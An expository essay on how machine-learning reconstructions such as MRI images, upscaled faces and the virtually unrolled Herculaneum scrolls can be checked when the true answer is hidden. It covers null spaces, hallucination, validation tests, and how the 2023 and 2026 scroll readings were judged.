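# Validating machine learning reconstructions when no human can check the answer directly

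## What it takes to check a reconstruction whose answer is hidden

A reconstruction is an image, text, structure or signal that someone infers from indirect or incomplete measurements. A hospital scanner, for example, records radio signals from a patient's head, and software turns them into a picture of the brain. Mathematicians call such a task an inverse problem because it works backward from effects to their cause. It is usually easy to use physics to predict what an instrument will record from a known object. Inferring the object from the recording is harder because different objects can produce the same recording, and machine learning has become a common way to choose among the possible objects. Judging that choice requires the ground truth, which is the true answer as known from a source other than the reconstruction, and in many applications nobody has it. Software testers call a similar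 difficulty the oracle problem, which *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) defines as a situation where verifying the result of a test is extremely difficult or impossible.

### One measurement, many answers

Suppose two cells each contain an unknown amount of a substance, and the only available instrument measures their total, which is 10. The pairs (5, 5) and (9, 1) both fit that reading, as does every other pair with the same sum. A more precise instrument of the same kind would not help, because it would still give only one number for two unknowns. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) point out in *The troublesome kernel*, a mathematical study of imaging methods, that whenever there are fewer measurements than unknowns, infinitely many candidates yield the same data, even without noise.

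The answer a method returns depends on its prior, the assumptions about likely answers that are built into it or learned before the data come in. In older methods a researcher writes the prior down, for instance as a rule that images have few sharp edges. In machine learning the prior comes from training examples. If one cell was nearly full and the other nearly empty in most of the examples, the method will tend to return (9, 1). If the examples had been evenly filled pairs, it would return (5, 5) for the same reading of the same cells.

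Any change that adds to one cell what it takes from the other leaves the measured total at 10. Such changes make up the null space, the part of the answer that the measurement cannot register. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) calls this part "invisible" to the imaging system. The answer (9, 1) splits into (5, 5), which the total supports, and (4, −4), which lies in the null space. Returning (5, 5) is no more neutral than returning (9, 1), because it assumes that the invisible part is zero. With real instruments, some features do leave a trace in the data, but it is too faint to distinguish from noise. The paper includes these features in a generalised null space, because a method needs a prior to fill them in too.

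A hallucination is a feature of the output that comes from the prior or from processing rather than from the measured object. Ordinary blur is also an error, but it does not count as a hallucination. Hallucinations can be hard to separate from other errors even when the ground truth is known. Bhadra and colleagues show that a map of the differences between output and truth mixes errors due to the prior with errors from a faulty model of the instrument or its noise.

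The obvious first check is to compute the measurement that the reconstruction would produce and compare it with the data. This catches gross mistakes, but (9, 1) matches a total of 10 even if the true values are different. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) shows that if noise shifts a reading by less than some amount ε, and a method's outputs always agree with the data to within that noise, then any detail the method hallucinates changes the noiseless measurement by at most 2ε. If the reading for the two cells may be off by almost 1, the output's total can differ from the true total by at most 2, but the bound does not limit how that total is split between the cells.

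They also derive a lower bound on the worst-case error for a given reading, equal to half the distance between the two most different realistic objects that fit it. Any reconstruction must be at least that far from one of the two, and either could be the true object. A better network cannot lower this bound, but a different measurement can.

### Why a sharp, plausible output is weak evidence

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that turns small, blurry photographs of faces into large, sharp ones. In one example, it enlarges the picture 32 times in each direction, so each pixel of input becomes 1,024 pixels of output. The program searches the faces that a neural network can generate for one that shrinks back to the original picture. Many do, and they look like different people. The paper acknowledges that, without the ground truth, any of them could be the source.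 Earlier programs were trained to minimise the average squared error, so they tended to return the average of all the candidates, which is a blur. PULSE returns a single candidate, which is sharper but based on no further evidence about the person in the photograph.

The two cells show how sharpness can reduce accuracy. Suppose the true pair is (9, 1) half the time and (1, 9) the other half. The average, (5, 5), never occurs, and its squared distance from the truth is always 32. Picking one of the two realistic pairs at random gives an error of 0 half the time and 128 the other half, which averages 64, twice the error of the unrealistic answer. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) established that, in general, a method close to the limit of what is achievable can look more natural only by becoming less accurate. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024)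 proved that perfect realism also entails at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem, where uncertainty is measured by how widely the errors spread. If the data nearly determine the answer, even twice the inherent uncertainty is small, and a sharp output may well be right. But sharpness doesn't indicate whether the data were sufficient, whereas a blur at least shows where they were not.

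Training on real examples does not remove the problem, but it makes the errors resemble real things. Gottschling and colleagues trained a network to recover a brain image containing two artificial details, a small Mickey Mouse and a thumb, from a fifth of the full set of measurements. The network recovered that image well, but when given measurements of the same brain without the Mickey Mouse, it put one in. Their theorem explains that this happens because a detail in or near the null space barely changes the measurements, so a method that correctly returns the detail when it is present will also return it when it is absent. In the same way, a method that correctly answers (9, 1) when given a total of 10 will also answer (9, 1) when the truth is (5, 5). The network did not wrongly insert the thumb, which shows that not every learned detail causes this error. The theorem applies to any reconstruction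 method, including those with hand-written priors.

Gaps in the training data are sometimes to blame for failed reconstructions, and some failures are visible. According to *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023), users of PULSE quickly found that it did poorly on people with non-Caucasian features. In the study's own run on 30,000 portraits, PULSE produced no output for 7,908.

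An experiment by Iagaru and colleagues separates errors caused by gaps in the training data from errors caused by ambiguous input. They trained networks to sharpen shrunken images of handwritten digits, and left every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. The network trained without noise made no hallucinations on the first 100 test images, and it reconstructed even the missing digits accurately. With enough noise added, a 4 came back as a 9 and a 0 as an 8, and both outputs agreed with the input to within the noise. The first error may have arisen because the training set had 9s but no 4s. The training set had plenty of both 0s and 8s, so the second error arose because noise had made the two shapes hard to tell apart. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes artefacts that a viewer can often spot in the output alone from plausible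 but false details that only a comparison with the truth reveals.

Software without a learned prior can also make plausible errors. In 2013 David Kriesel reported in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that office scanners were replacing digits with other, equally crisp digits. To save space, the software stored one copy of any patches of the page it classed as identical and reused it for the rest, so a 65 in a cost table became an 85. He and his colleagues noticed the fault on a construction plan only because a room labelled 22 square metres was visibly smaller than its neighbour, labelled 14. Xerox (2013) called the problem unlikely for normal office documents at factory settings, but a low chance of error could not establish that a particular scan was correct once the paper had been thrown away. In *Conference call with Xerox*, Kriesel recalls telling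 the company's Francis Tse that if he claimed such a scan was wrong, nobody could prove otherwise, and Tse agreed.

### Where the true answer is

The discarded paper is unusual because anyone who looked could once have seen the answer. More often, something else prevents us from checking a reconstruction, and it matters a good deal what that is.

Sometimes a correct answer exists, but checking it directly would destroy the object that contains it. A sealed, carbonised scroll has letters inside, but unrolling it by hand may leave nothing to read. Researchers can test their method on similar objects that are already open, but must then argue that the sealed one is similar enough for the results to apply.

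Sometimes the true answer can be obtained, but doing so is expensive or slow. For example, a program can predict a protein's shape before laboratory work determines it. Comparing the prediction with the measured shape is the cleanest test, provided the prediction is fixed before the measurement is available.

Nobody will ever directly observe some events, such as two black holes merging in a distant galaxy. No later experiment will supply the answer, so the only cases with known answers are artificial ones. Gravitational-wave astronomers and the teams behind the first black hole image did not originally rely on machine learning, but the ways they checked their work are relevant to reconstructions that do.

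### The kinds of check

In a held-out check, someone keeps a set of true answers from the method and its makers, then compares the method's outputs with those answers. This exposes a method that has memorised its training examples, but not failures on objects unlike those in the test set. An average score can hide a small false detail among thousands of correct pixels. The held-out answers must also be true. A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction, often corrected by a person, that developers reuse as training data. Testing against pseudo-labels measures agreement with the earlier model, including its mistakes.

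A planted-signal test adds a known signal to the data to see whether the method finds it. Many airports test their baggage screeners this way, projecting stored images of dangerous objects onto X-rays of passengers' bags, because real threats are too rare to show how many a screener misses. The test exposes poor sensitivity only to the kinds of signal that someone thought to plant. An unrealistic planted signal may also be easier to find than a real one. Monichetti and Snyder's *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (2000), written for the airport system, therefore proposes comparing screeners' hits, misses and false alarms on real and projected threats.

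A null test does the reverse, running the method on data that contain no signal, to see whether it detects one anyway. In the best-known example, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2010) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner to show that a standard analysis could find activity in it (*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*). The lead researcher told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that the aim was to get colleagues to correct for the number of comparisons they make. A brain scan has about 130,000 voxels, the small cubes that make up the image. If the analysis wrongly flags one empty voxel in a thousand, it will flag around 130 of them. The false positive rate, which is how often a method or reader reports something that is not there, is then 0.1% per voxel and close to 100% per scan, so the figure means little unless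 it is clear which of the two is being counted. A null test exposes such false alarms, but it cannot show that a method detects anything real, because a method that never reports anything would also pass.

A perturbation test changes the input in a way that must change a sound method's answer. Software engineers call a version of this metamorphic testing. *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) explains that people can often predict how two outputs should be related without knowing what either should be. If the amounts in both cells double, the total becomes 20, and the answer should double too. The test exposes a method that ignores the data and still returns (9, 1). But a method that moves from (9, 1) to (18, 2) passes, even if the truth was (5, 5) and then (10, 10).

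Another way to check a reconstruction is to alter it. Iagaru and colleagues paste a different detail into a finished reconstruction, remove the part of the change that the instrument would have registered, and see whether the result still looks realistic. On satellite images, they could replace buildings in good repair with dilapidated ones and still have a realistic picture that fitted the data, so no method could have determined the buildings' condition from that input. When they tried to remove a group of houses, the result was an implausible smear, which is good evidence that the houses were there. The procedure requires a known, linear model of the instrument, and someone has to think of the right detail to paste.

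A physical check measures the same object separately, using a different effect or a better instrument. Weighing the left cell on its own would settle the two-cell problem. Only this kind of check shrinks the null space, and it exposes hallucinations that agree perfectly with the original data. It still misses errors in anything the second instrument also fails to register.

In a blind reading, experts interpret the output without knowing who made it, what others read in it or what anyone expects. This exposes wishful reading, a serious danger with faint letters and ambiguous shadows, but it does not reveal a false feature already in the image. For example, ten experts working independently would all have read Kriesel's altered figure as 85.

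Independent replication means obtaining the same result with different people, code or data. It exposes programming mistakes and the effect of one team's choices, but not an error that every team shares, such as one caused by a common prior or a gap in data they all used. Running the same system again is a much weaker test. One of the scanners Kriesel tried gave different wrong numbers on each run, which would have alerted anyone who scanned a page twice, but the other made the same errors every time.

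## How the first Herculaneum readings of 2023 were checked

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 buried a villa at Herculaneum, near Naples, and its library of papyrus scrolls. The heat turned the scrolls to charcoal, and the lack of oxygen kept them from burning away. *The Herculaneum Papyri*, by the classicist Robert Fowler (2024), reports that excavators recovered about 1,800 whole and broken rolls from 1752 onwards, and that perhaps 300 scrolls remain to be unrolled. Early attempts to open the scrolls did terrible damage, because people cut them in half lengthwise or scraped away each layer, once copied, to reach the next.

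In 2023, entrants in the Vesuvius Challenge, a public competition, used machine learning to read text inside a scroll that was still rolled up. Nobody could open the scroll to check their readings, so the organisers had to rely on tests with opened fragments, comparisons between entrants' results and the judgement of papyrologists, the scholars who read ancient papyri.

### Ink that X-rays barely register

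A computed tomography (CT) scanner takes X-ray images of an object from many angles, and software uses them to calculate how strongly each point inside absorbs X-rays. Writing stands out if the ink absorbs more X-rays than the page. In 2015 Brent Seales, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, used such a scan to read two chapters of Leviticus, written in ink containing metal, in a burnt roll from En-Gedi in Israel.

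The Herculaneum scribes mostly used ink made from soot or ground charcoal, water and a binder such as gum arabic. The eruption turned the papyrus to carbon too, so the ink and papyrus absorb X-rays almost equally. *EduceLab-Scrolls* (Parsons, Parker and colleagues, 2023), a study from Seales's laboratory, reports that the older method of flattening a scan produces a blank page. A few inks contain metal, but a survey cited in the study found lead associated with the ink in only 2 of 38 fragments. Ink without metal may still differ from bare papyrus in texture or shape, but the ink layer is only about 5 to 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) thick, so a scan needs voxels of about that size to capture such differences.

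### The letters reported in 2015 and 2016

Physicists had earlier tried to get around the problem with phase-contrast tomography. X-rays weaken as they pass through a material, and their waves also shift slightly. Two materials that absorb X-rays almost equally can shift the waves by different amounts, and a detector some distance behind the object records these shifts as small changes in brightness.

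In December 2013 Vito Mocella's group scanned an unopened scroll, PHerc. Paris 4, and a fragment of an opened one at the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF), a particle accelerator in Grenoble. The competition's entrants would read PHerc. Paris 4 ten years later. According to ESRF's *Ancient scrolls charred by the eruption of Mount Vesuvius* (2015), the group found two short sequences of letters in a hidden layer of the fragment, meaning "would fall" and "would say". They also assembled an almost complete Greek alphabet from letters in several places inside the rolled scroll. Daniel Delattre, the group's papyrologist, recalled in EPS News' *Ancient books destroyed by the eruption of Mount Vesuvius* (2015) that they first made "several trials to select the most readable samples".

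Selecting samples in this way weakens the evidence. Papyrus is a mesh of crossing plant fibres, and many Greek capitals consist of straight strokes, so anyone who searches enough fibres will find some shapes that look like letters. A figure showing only these matches does not show how many places the searchers passed over. A null test, in which people search blank carbonised papyrus in the same way and count the letters they find, could have measured the problem.

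Seales had helped to prepare the experiment but received the data only after publication. He told Smithsonian magazine (*Buried by the Ash of Vesuvius*) that he found no contrast where there was ink, and he thought the group had seen "ghosts", chance patterns in the fibres. Mocella insisted that the letters were real. Some other scholars were also cautious, partly because the group had not published enough for anyone to repeat the analysis.

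A second group, Bukreeva, Mittone and colleagues (2016), made larger claims about two other rolls, PHerc. 375 and PHerc. 495. In *Virtual unrolling and deciphering of Herculaneum papyri by X-ray phase-contrast tomography*, they reported several words, a complete alphabet for each roll and a coronis, a sign scribes used to mark the end of a section. They had first run a planted-signal test, in which they wrote letters and numbers on papyrus, rolled it up, carbonised it and recovered the writing from a scan. But their ink contained lead, which gives a much stronger signal than carbon, and recovering real writing does not show how often a method finds writing on a blank sheet. The resolution of their images was about 100 micrometres, at least ten times the thickness that Parsons and colleagues give for the ink.

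Members of the group soon warned, in *Investigating Herculaneum papyri* (Bukreeva, Alessandrelli and colleagues, 2017), that holes, tears, sand and flattening errors can all "imitate" text. They also reported a passage of up to fourteen lines but admitted that it was unclear, and they called any attempt to reconstruct another passage "haphazard". Physics World reported that two papyrologists from the same national research council as the physicists were working on the text with them, so the papyrologists' reading was not blind.

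Later assessments were skeptical. Fowler writes that the 2013 scan "did not produce the results hoped for", and Parsons and colleagues note that the phase-contrast claims led to no further discoveries or continuing scholarly work. Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues describe both groups' results as "candidate text signals" in *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus*. All these critics had ties to the Vesuvius Challenge, which pursued a competing approach, though Delattre himself later joined its panel of judges. None of their remarks proves that a particular letter was false, but isolated letters chosen by the people who hoped to find them could not settle the matter. Parsons and colleagues set a more demanding standard, under which letters should form lines with regular size, spacing and margins.

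### From a scan to a page

The 2023 readings depended on three steps, each of which can introduce its own errors. The first was the scan, made in 2019, when Seales's team imaged PHerc. Paris 4 at Diamond Light Source, an accelerator near Oxford, with voxels 7.9 micrometres wide. The scan produced a stack of cross-sections in which the rolled papyrus appears as a tangle of thin, bent lines.

Next, someone had to trace a single sheet through that tangle, a step called segmentation. Three full-time employees of the competition did most of this work, using a program called Volume Cartographer and correcting its output by hand. Vesuvius Challenge (2024) put the labour cost at more than $100 per square centimetre. Software then flattened the traced surface into a thin slab that included some of the material just above and below it. If the tracer slips from one turn of the scroll to the next, the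 flattened sheet will join parts of two different columns, and the text will be wrong even if every letter is genuine.

The last step was to find the ink. In Parsons and colleagues' method, a neural network receives a small block of the slab and estimates whether there is ink at its centre. The program repeats this across the whole sheet and plots the estimates as an image. The network has no information about alphabets, handwriting or Greek, and letters appear only when thousands of separate estimates are combined.

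### Calibration on opened fragments

Parsons and colleagues could check their method on pieces that had broken off scrolls during earlier attempts to open them. The writing on the fragments' exposed surfaces is hard to see by eye but stands out sharply in infrared photographs. These photographs record infrared light reflected from the surface, while CT scans measure how the material absorbs X-rays, so the photographs also serve as a physical check. The researchers aligned the photographs with the scans and marked each pixel as ink or not ink.

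They then divided the surface of each of four fragments in half, which gave eight regions, and trained eight networks. Each network learned from seven regions and predicted the ink in the eighth. With this method, called eight-fold cross-validation, they could check the predictions for every region using a network that had not trained on it.

Of the pixels that the networks marked as ink, 58% really were ink (a precision of 0.58). The networks marked 41% of the real ink pixels (a recall of 0.41) and 5.1% of the blank pixels (a false positive rate of 0.051). These figures imply that ink covered roughly 15% of the area. Out of every 1,000 pixels, about 147 were ink, and the networks found 60 of them. They also marked about 44 of the 853 blank pixels. Because most of the surface was blank, a false positive rate of about 5% still meant that about four in ten of the marked pixels were wrong.

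Pixel scores are a poor measure of whether a person can read the result. If a network draws a stroke slightly too wide, it gets every pixel along the edge wrong, yet the letter looks the same. A short false bar adds only a few wrong pixels but may turn one letter into another. So Parsons and colleagues also gave the predicted images to a Herculaneum papyrologist who did not know these fragments, and compared the papyrologist's transcription with one based on the infrared photographs, which contained 125 characters.

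The scholar's recall was 0.42, and the false positive rate was 0.18. A false positive rate for letters has no obvious denominator, because there is no fixed number of places where a reader could see a letter that isn't there. If the researchers divided the number of wrong letters by the number of characters in the true text, the results for all four fragments correspond to whole numbers of letters. The last two columns below give the counts based on that assumption.

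| Fragment | Characters in the infrared text | Recall | False positive rate | Letters read correctly | Letters read wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 59 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 24 | 13 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 16 | 3 |
| All | 125 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 53 | 23 |

By these counts, the scholar read 76 letters and got 23 wrong. On the first fragment, wrong letters outnumbered right ones. The scoring was strict because it included letters the scholar had marked as uncertain. Wherever the scholar was wrong, there was a real letter, and the network had typically found only some of its strokes. In this script, for example, an epsilon without its middle bar looks like a sigma. Parsons and colleagues conclude that their method does not hallucinate substantially. That is fair if it means the method did not invent whole letters, but anyone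 relying on the transcription would still have had about 30% of the letters wrong.

Cross-validation on the fragments also did not test whether the networks would work on a sealed scroll. Each network was trained on the other half of the fragment it was tested on, so none had to deal with an unfamiliar scroll or a different kind of scan. The voxels in the sealed scroll's scan were about two and a half times as wide as those in the fragment scans. By the summer of 2023, hundreds of teams had built models for the fragments in a separate Kaggle contest, but these models did not seem to work on the sealed scroll. Vesuvius Challenge's *$12,000 Ink Detection Followup Prize (28 Aug)* offered money for ways to solve this problem. The fragment tests had shown that CT scans can contain a usable trace of carbon ink, but their error rates could not simply be applied to readings from the sealed scroll.

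### One word, two training routes

Casey Handmer, a startup founder who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, found the first clue from inside the sealed scroll after spending hours examining flattened sheets from the scan. In early August 2023 he described a cracked texture, or "crackle", that seemed to follow the shapes of letters. One patch looked like a pi or the bottom of an eta. The pattern could not be a neural network's hallucination, because no network had produced it. But it could still have been another false sighting, because Handmer, like the 2015 group, had searched a large area by eye for anything resembling writing. Others could test his idea by training a network on a few patches of crackle. If crackle was ink, the network should find more of it elsewhere, and the new patches should form writing.

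Vesuvius Challenge's *First word discovered in unopened Herculaneum scroll by 21yo computer science student* (2023) describes how Luke Farritor trained a network on the crackle he could find, used its output to locate more, and added that to the training data. He collected a few dozen strokes and some complete letters. The network was soon marking traces that he could not see himself, and in one place they spelled ΠΟΡΦΥΡΑϹ, *porphyras*, a word to do with the colour purple.

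Youssef Nader, a graduate student in Berlin, began with the winning models from the Kaggle contest. He first trained a network on unlabelled data from the scroll, to adapt it to that kind of scan, and then on the fragments, whose labels came from infrared photographs. The network revealed some letters without using crackle. Nader traced what looked like letter shapes, added the tracings to the labels, retrained the network and repeated the process. Eventually he removed the fragments from the training data, so the final models had learned only from these pseudo-labels inside the sealed scroll. They showed the same word as Farritor's model, but more clearly.

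The agreement between the two routes is much more convincing because they began with different evidence. Crackle might have been damage to the papyrus unrelated to ink, and a network trained on fragments might have responded to some feature of the new scan that only resembled ink. But these two mistakes would be unlikely to produce the same letters.

The two routes were not entirely separate, however. Nader had seen Farritor's early results on social media and chose to work on the same area. That did no harm in itself, because confirming a word requires looking in the same place. The risk came from tracing the letters, since someone who has seen a word in one image may be more likely to interpret a smudge in another as part of that word. Nader's earliest image, made before he had traced anything in the scroll, is therefore better independent evidence than the clear one that won him a prize.

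Pseudo-labels can make a guess look like a finding. Suppose a network gives a faint line a 30% chance of being ink, and its user decides the line is part of a letter and labels it as ink. After training on that label, the network might give the same line 90%. The image looks more convincing, although nobody has measured anything new. Averaging noisy images can similarly reproduce the template used to align them. Retraining can also make a false stroke fade. If most of the labelled strokes are real, the network learns their common features, and a stroke without those features may get a lower score. To tell which has happened, a researcher can leave a labelled area out of the training data and check whether the network still detects the strokes there.

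Shortly before the October announcement, Nader's model produced a much larger image, showing four and a half columns of text separated by margins. A network that receives only a small patch at a time has no information about where a column should end. The blank margins were therefore a useful, if informal, null test, unless someone had labelled them as blank.

The prize for the first letters required at least ten letters within four square centimetres. After a technical review, the organisers sent a newer version of Farritor's image to a panel of papyrologists. Working separately, they all marked 13 letters and rated their confidence in each as over 80%, between 50% and 80%, or under 50%. One pointed out that the letters could form a noun or an adjective, and that the final sigma might belong to the next word. They agreed more strongly about Nader's image, and began to suggest words in the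 lines above and below.

The panelists marked the letters separately, but their readings were not fully blind. Seales had already shown Farritor's first picture to the project's papyrologists, who read the word at once, so any of them who then sat on the panel knew what to expect. Expectation is a weaker explanation for that first reading, because the word is rare in ancient texts. The confidence levels showed which letters were doubtful, but without the true text nobody could check whether a reader who claimed 80% confidence was right 80% of the time.

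### How the judges reviewed the Grand Prize entries

The $700,000 Grand Prize required much more text. The rules in Vesuvius Challenge's *$700k/$100k/$50k Grand Prize (Dec 31)* called for four passages of at least 140 consecutive characters, with no more than 15% missing or illegible, which meant at least 119 legible characters in each. Papyrologists often restore damaged words from their knowledge of Greek, so the rules counted a letter only if a reader could identify it on its own. Images had to come directly from the software, without characters added by hand. Entrants also had to explain how they had guarded against hallucination, and the rules strongly discouraged networks with an input window more than half a millimetre wide.

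A technical team was to examine each method before the papyrologists judged the text. Vesuvius Challenge reports that in January 2024 the team audited the code and ran it themselves, obtaining images similar to those submitted. The papyrologists reviewed 15 columns of text in anonymised entries. Working independently, they each recovered the most text from the same entry, which was submitted by Nader, Farritor and Julian Schilliger, a robotics student in Zürich. It contained more than 2,000 characters and met the criteria. Most of the organisers had thought there was less than a 30% chance that any entry would do so.

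The legibility criterion was demanding, but it did not measure accuracy. A letter counted if experts could identify it, and the fragment tests had already shown that experts can misidentify a letter when some of its strokes are missing. The sealed scroll had no infrared photograph to reveal such mistakes. Agreement between the papyrologists was the best available substitute, and it could expose letters open to several readings. But they could also have agreed on a letter that looked clear but was wrong, like the altered digits in Kriesel's scans.

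Removing names from the entries protected against favouritism but did less to keep the readers free of expectations, because all the entries showed the same part of the scroll. A papyrologist who had worked out a line from one picture would find it difficult to look at the next without that line in mind. Fowler describes how the organisers of the early work on the scrolls limited this problem by hiring draughtsmen who knew no Greek to copy the writing, so that they would draw only what they saw and not what they thought the text should be.

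By rerunning the code, the technical team could rule out that someone had painted letters onto an image after the software produced it. Rerunning the code could not rule out that an entrant had hidden a picture in the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because the program would reproduce that picture every time. Reading the code and the training data gives some protection against this. It is less help with honest mistakes in the labels, because a doubtful stroke does not look suspicious among thousands of others.

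### What agreement between entries could show

The organisers cited two kinds of agreement as evidence against hallucination. The winning team obtained matching results from three network designs, the best of which was based on TimeSformer, a model originally intended for video. Other teams, using their own models and training labels, produced extremely similar images of the same area.

A letter produced by a quirk of one network design would probably not have appeared in the output of the other two. But different designs can learn the same mistake from the same labels. The winners also used label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less than certain, and varied which parts of the labelled data they held out for validation. Both measures discourage a network from memorising its labels, but they cannot correct a stroke that a person has traced wrongly in the same way throughout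 the data.

Agreement between teams is better evidence, although the teams had a lot in common. They all worked from one scan of the scroll, so a flaw in the scan could have affected everyone. They also used the same traced sheets from the organisers, so if the tracing had slipped from one layer to another, every team would have inherited the error. The competition was also designed to encourage sharing. Winners of intermediate prizes had to publish their code or research, and Farritor's and Nader's October submissions were available online, so later entrants could start from methods and pictures of letters that they had not found themselves.

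Schilliger's program, which traced the papyrus largely automatically, partly addressed the problem of the shared sheets. When the team applied it to areas that the organisers' staff had already traced by hand, the same writing appeared, so the text was unlikely to be a product of the manual tracings. The program also revealed writing in places that those tracings had not covered, including the outermost layer of the scroll. It still used the same scan, however, so the comparison did not test for faults in the scan itself.

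### What small windows prevent

The organisers' third argument was that a network examines only a small area, or window, at one time. In scans with voxels of about 8 micrometres, a window of 64 by 64 pixels is about half a millimetre wide, much smaller than a letter. For example, a scrap of another Herculaneum scroll that Seales scanned in 2017 was three millimetres across and bore a single sigma. A network with such a window may receive part of a stroke but never a whole word, so it cannot use the first half of a word to guess the second. Some networks returned only "ink" or "no ink" for each window. The organisers concluded that such models were extremely unlikely to hallucinate shapes that look like letters.

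The network's small input window is a convincing argument that it did not make up Greek. A language model can complete a damaged sentence with words that fit, and an image generator can draw a letter that appeared often in its training data, but a network restricted to half a millimetre has too little context to do either. The winners also compared windows of different sizes, a sensible precaution because letters that appeared only with the larger windows would have been suspect.

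The network can still be biased within the window. If its training labels show strokes with smooth edges and an even width, it may learn to fill gaps in faint lines or straighten ragged ones. It may also mistake fibres for ink. Fibres run along and across the sheet, as many strokes do, so these errors could look like the bars and uprights of letters. Filling a small gap in an upright is harmless if the scribe drew the whole line, but a false crossbar could turn two iotas into an eta.

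The person who labels the ink can also introduce knowledge of Greek. Papyrus texture varies slightly from point to point, so a large enough network can memorise which patches its user labelled as ink. If the user traced a word they expected to find, the network can reproduce it patch by patch, even though no single window contains a letter. The small window therefore protects well in areas that nobody has labelled, but much less where someone has already traced the text.

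The contents of the scroll provide some further evidence. The papyrologists found connected Greek prose from a work that was new to them, including a passage in which the author asks whether scarce foods give more pleasure than plentiful ones and answers that they do not. A network that was wrong about individual strokes might turn an epsilon into a sigma, but it is hard to see how it could produce an argument that continues from line to line. The papyrologists did help to make the text coherent. In their draft transcription, they put restored letters in square brackets and dots under the many uncertain ones. The coherence of the Greek is therefore strong evidence that the writing is real, but much weaker evidence for any particular doubtful letter.

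The organisers' rules also allowed them to run an entrant's method on parts of the scrolls they had held back, to see whether it found new text there. No entrant could have traced letters in those parts, so the test would have separated what a network had learned about ink from what it had memorised. The organisers did not list this test among the reasons they gave in February 2024 for trusting the images. More recent Vesuvius Challenge rules require entrants to report results on held-out data with known ground truth, and allow the organisers to run the method on more data of that kind. Angelotti and colleagues, a group within the project that included Nader and Seales, later rescanned the scroll at higher resolution, saw the ink directly and confirmed the 2023 reading.

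## The complete Herculaneum scroll of 2026 and ink seen directly

In 2023 the judges had one scan of PHerc. Paris 4 and could not see most of the ink in it. In June 2026 Angelotti and colleagues reported on new, finer scans of three still-rolled scrolls. They read all the surviving text of one, PHerc. 1667. In PHerc. Paris 4 they could see ink directly in the scan, which provided a physical check on the 2023 reading. In PHerc. 139 they found a title that identifies the work as *On Gods*, Book 8, by the Epicurean philosopher Philodemus.

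PHerc. 1667 has the fullest text, but the study reports the strongest check, ink visible to the eye, only in PHerc. Paris 4. The text of PHerc. 1667 therefore still depends on neural networks and on the people who read their output.

### Reading PHerc. 1667 from end to end

The scroll PHerc. 1667 once stood 19 to 24 centimetres tall. Attempts to open it, the last in the 1980s, left a core 8 centimetres tall and 2 centimetres across. The core contains the lower parts of 22 columns from the end of a treatise on ethics, probably by a Stoic. Federica Nicolardi, who leads the project's papyrologists, told the University of Kentucky that the scroll had received a readability score of zero after the last attempt.

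For almost two years the team found no letters in scans with voxels of about 8 micrometres. In December 2025 they scanned the scroll again at ESRF, with 2.4 micrometre voxels, and ran a network on the new scan that had been trained only on three opened fragments, with labels from infrared photographs. Vesuvius Challenge's *Finally—letters in Scroll 4!* reports that 5 to 6 millimetre letters appeared at once. Nobody had yet marked any ink in this scroll, so these early images, like Nader's first one of PHerc. Paris 4, are better evidence than the clearer ones that followed.

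To get the clearer images, the team retrained the network on its own predictions. They fine-tuned it on a few labelled patches, ran it across the scroll, cropped the areas where new text had appeared, and added those to the training data as pseudo-labels. They did this five times, using three columns. Brent Seales told Scientific American, in *Ancient Roman scrolls destroyed by Mount Vesuvius digitally unrolled in full*, that the project needed a much faster way to label ink than by hand. The network's input window was about 0.6 millimetres wide and the team used no language model, so the main risk was false strokes rather than invented words.

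In a side experiment to examine what the repeated labelling achieved, Angelotti and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in their labels. All five started from the same network, pretrained on ordinary video clips, and trained for the same number of steps. The labels all came from a single column, and each network had a larger set than the last. The researchers then ran the networks on a column that none of them had trained on. Text near the top of that column gradually emerged as the label sets grew, and the improvement levelled off at around the fifth set.

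This is good evidence against memorisation, because the second column had no labels. But without labels there was also nothing to score the output against, and the researchers judged it by eye. A column can become easier to read because the network is finding more of the real strokes, or because it now extends and joins marks too readily. Researchers could tell these apart by hiding an opened fragment's infrared photograph from the network, running the same five rounds, and using the photograph to count true and false strokes after each. The network should also not report more ink in the blank margins between columns from round to round.

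Nine papyrologists transcribed and cross-checked the text. They accepted a reading only if it met three criteria:

- the traced surface lay tightly on the papyrus layer in the scan;
- the letter shapes stayed the same across repeated renderings or runs of the network;
- the papyrologists endorsed the reading independently or settled it by consensus.

Requiring a tight surface guards against tracings that slip from one turn of the scroll to the next. The software needed this supervision. Overlap between surfaces is commonly measured by the Dice score, which is twice the area two shapes share divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match. The network that proposed surfaces scored only 0.31 against surfaces marked by hand. Some of the shortfall is harmless, because the sheet is so thin that a shift of a voxel or two removes most of the overlap. Annotators still spent about 25 hours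 correcting each of the 31 turns, and they had to judge the result from the scan. Hendrik Schilling, who developed the tracing software, told Understanding AI, in *A volcano scorched hundreds of Roman scrolls*, that most scrolls have no reference showing what they look like unrolled.

Letter shapes can be consistent across repeated runs and still be wrong. Repeated runs expose strokes that appear or disappear with small changes in processing, but a network that misidentifies a fibre as a crossbar will probably do so every time, just as one of Kriesel's scanners repeated its wrong digits.

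The last criterion covers both letters that the readers identified independently and letters they agreed on after discussion. The transcription does not distinguish between the two, although independent agreement is stronger evidence. The reading was careful and expert but not blind, since all nine papyrologists co-authored the study and the University of Kentucky calls their team's contributions essential to creating the models as well as to interpreting the text.

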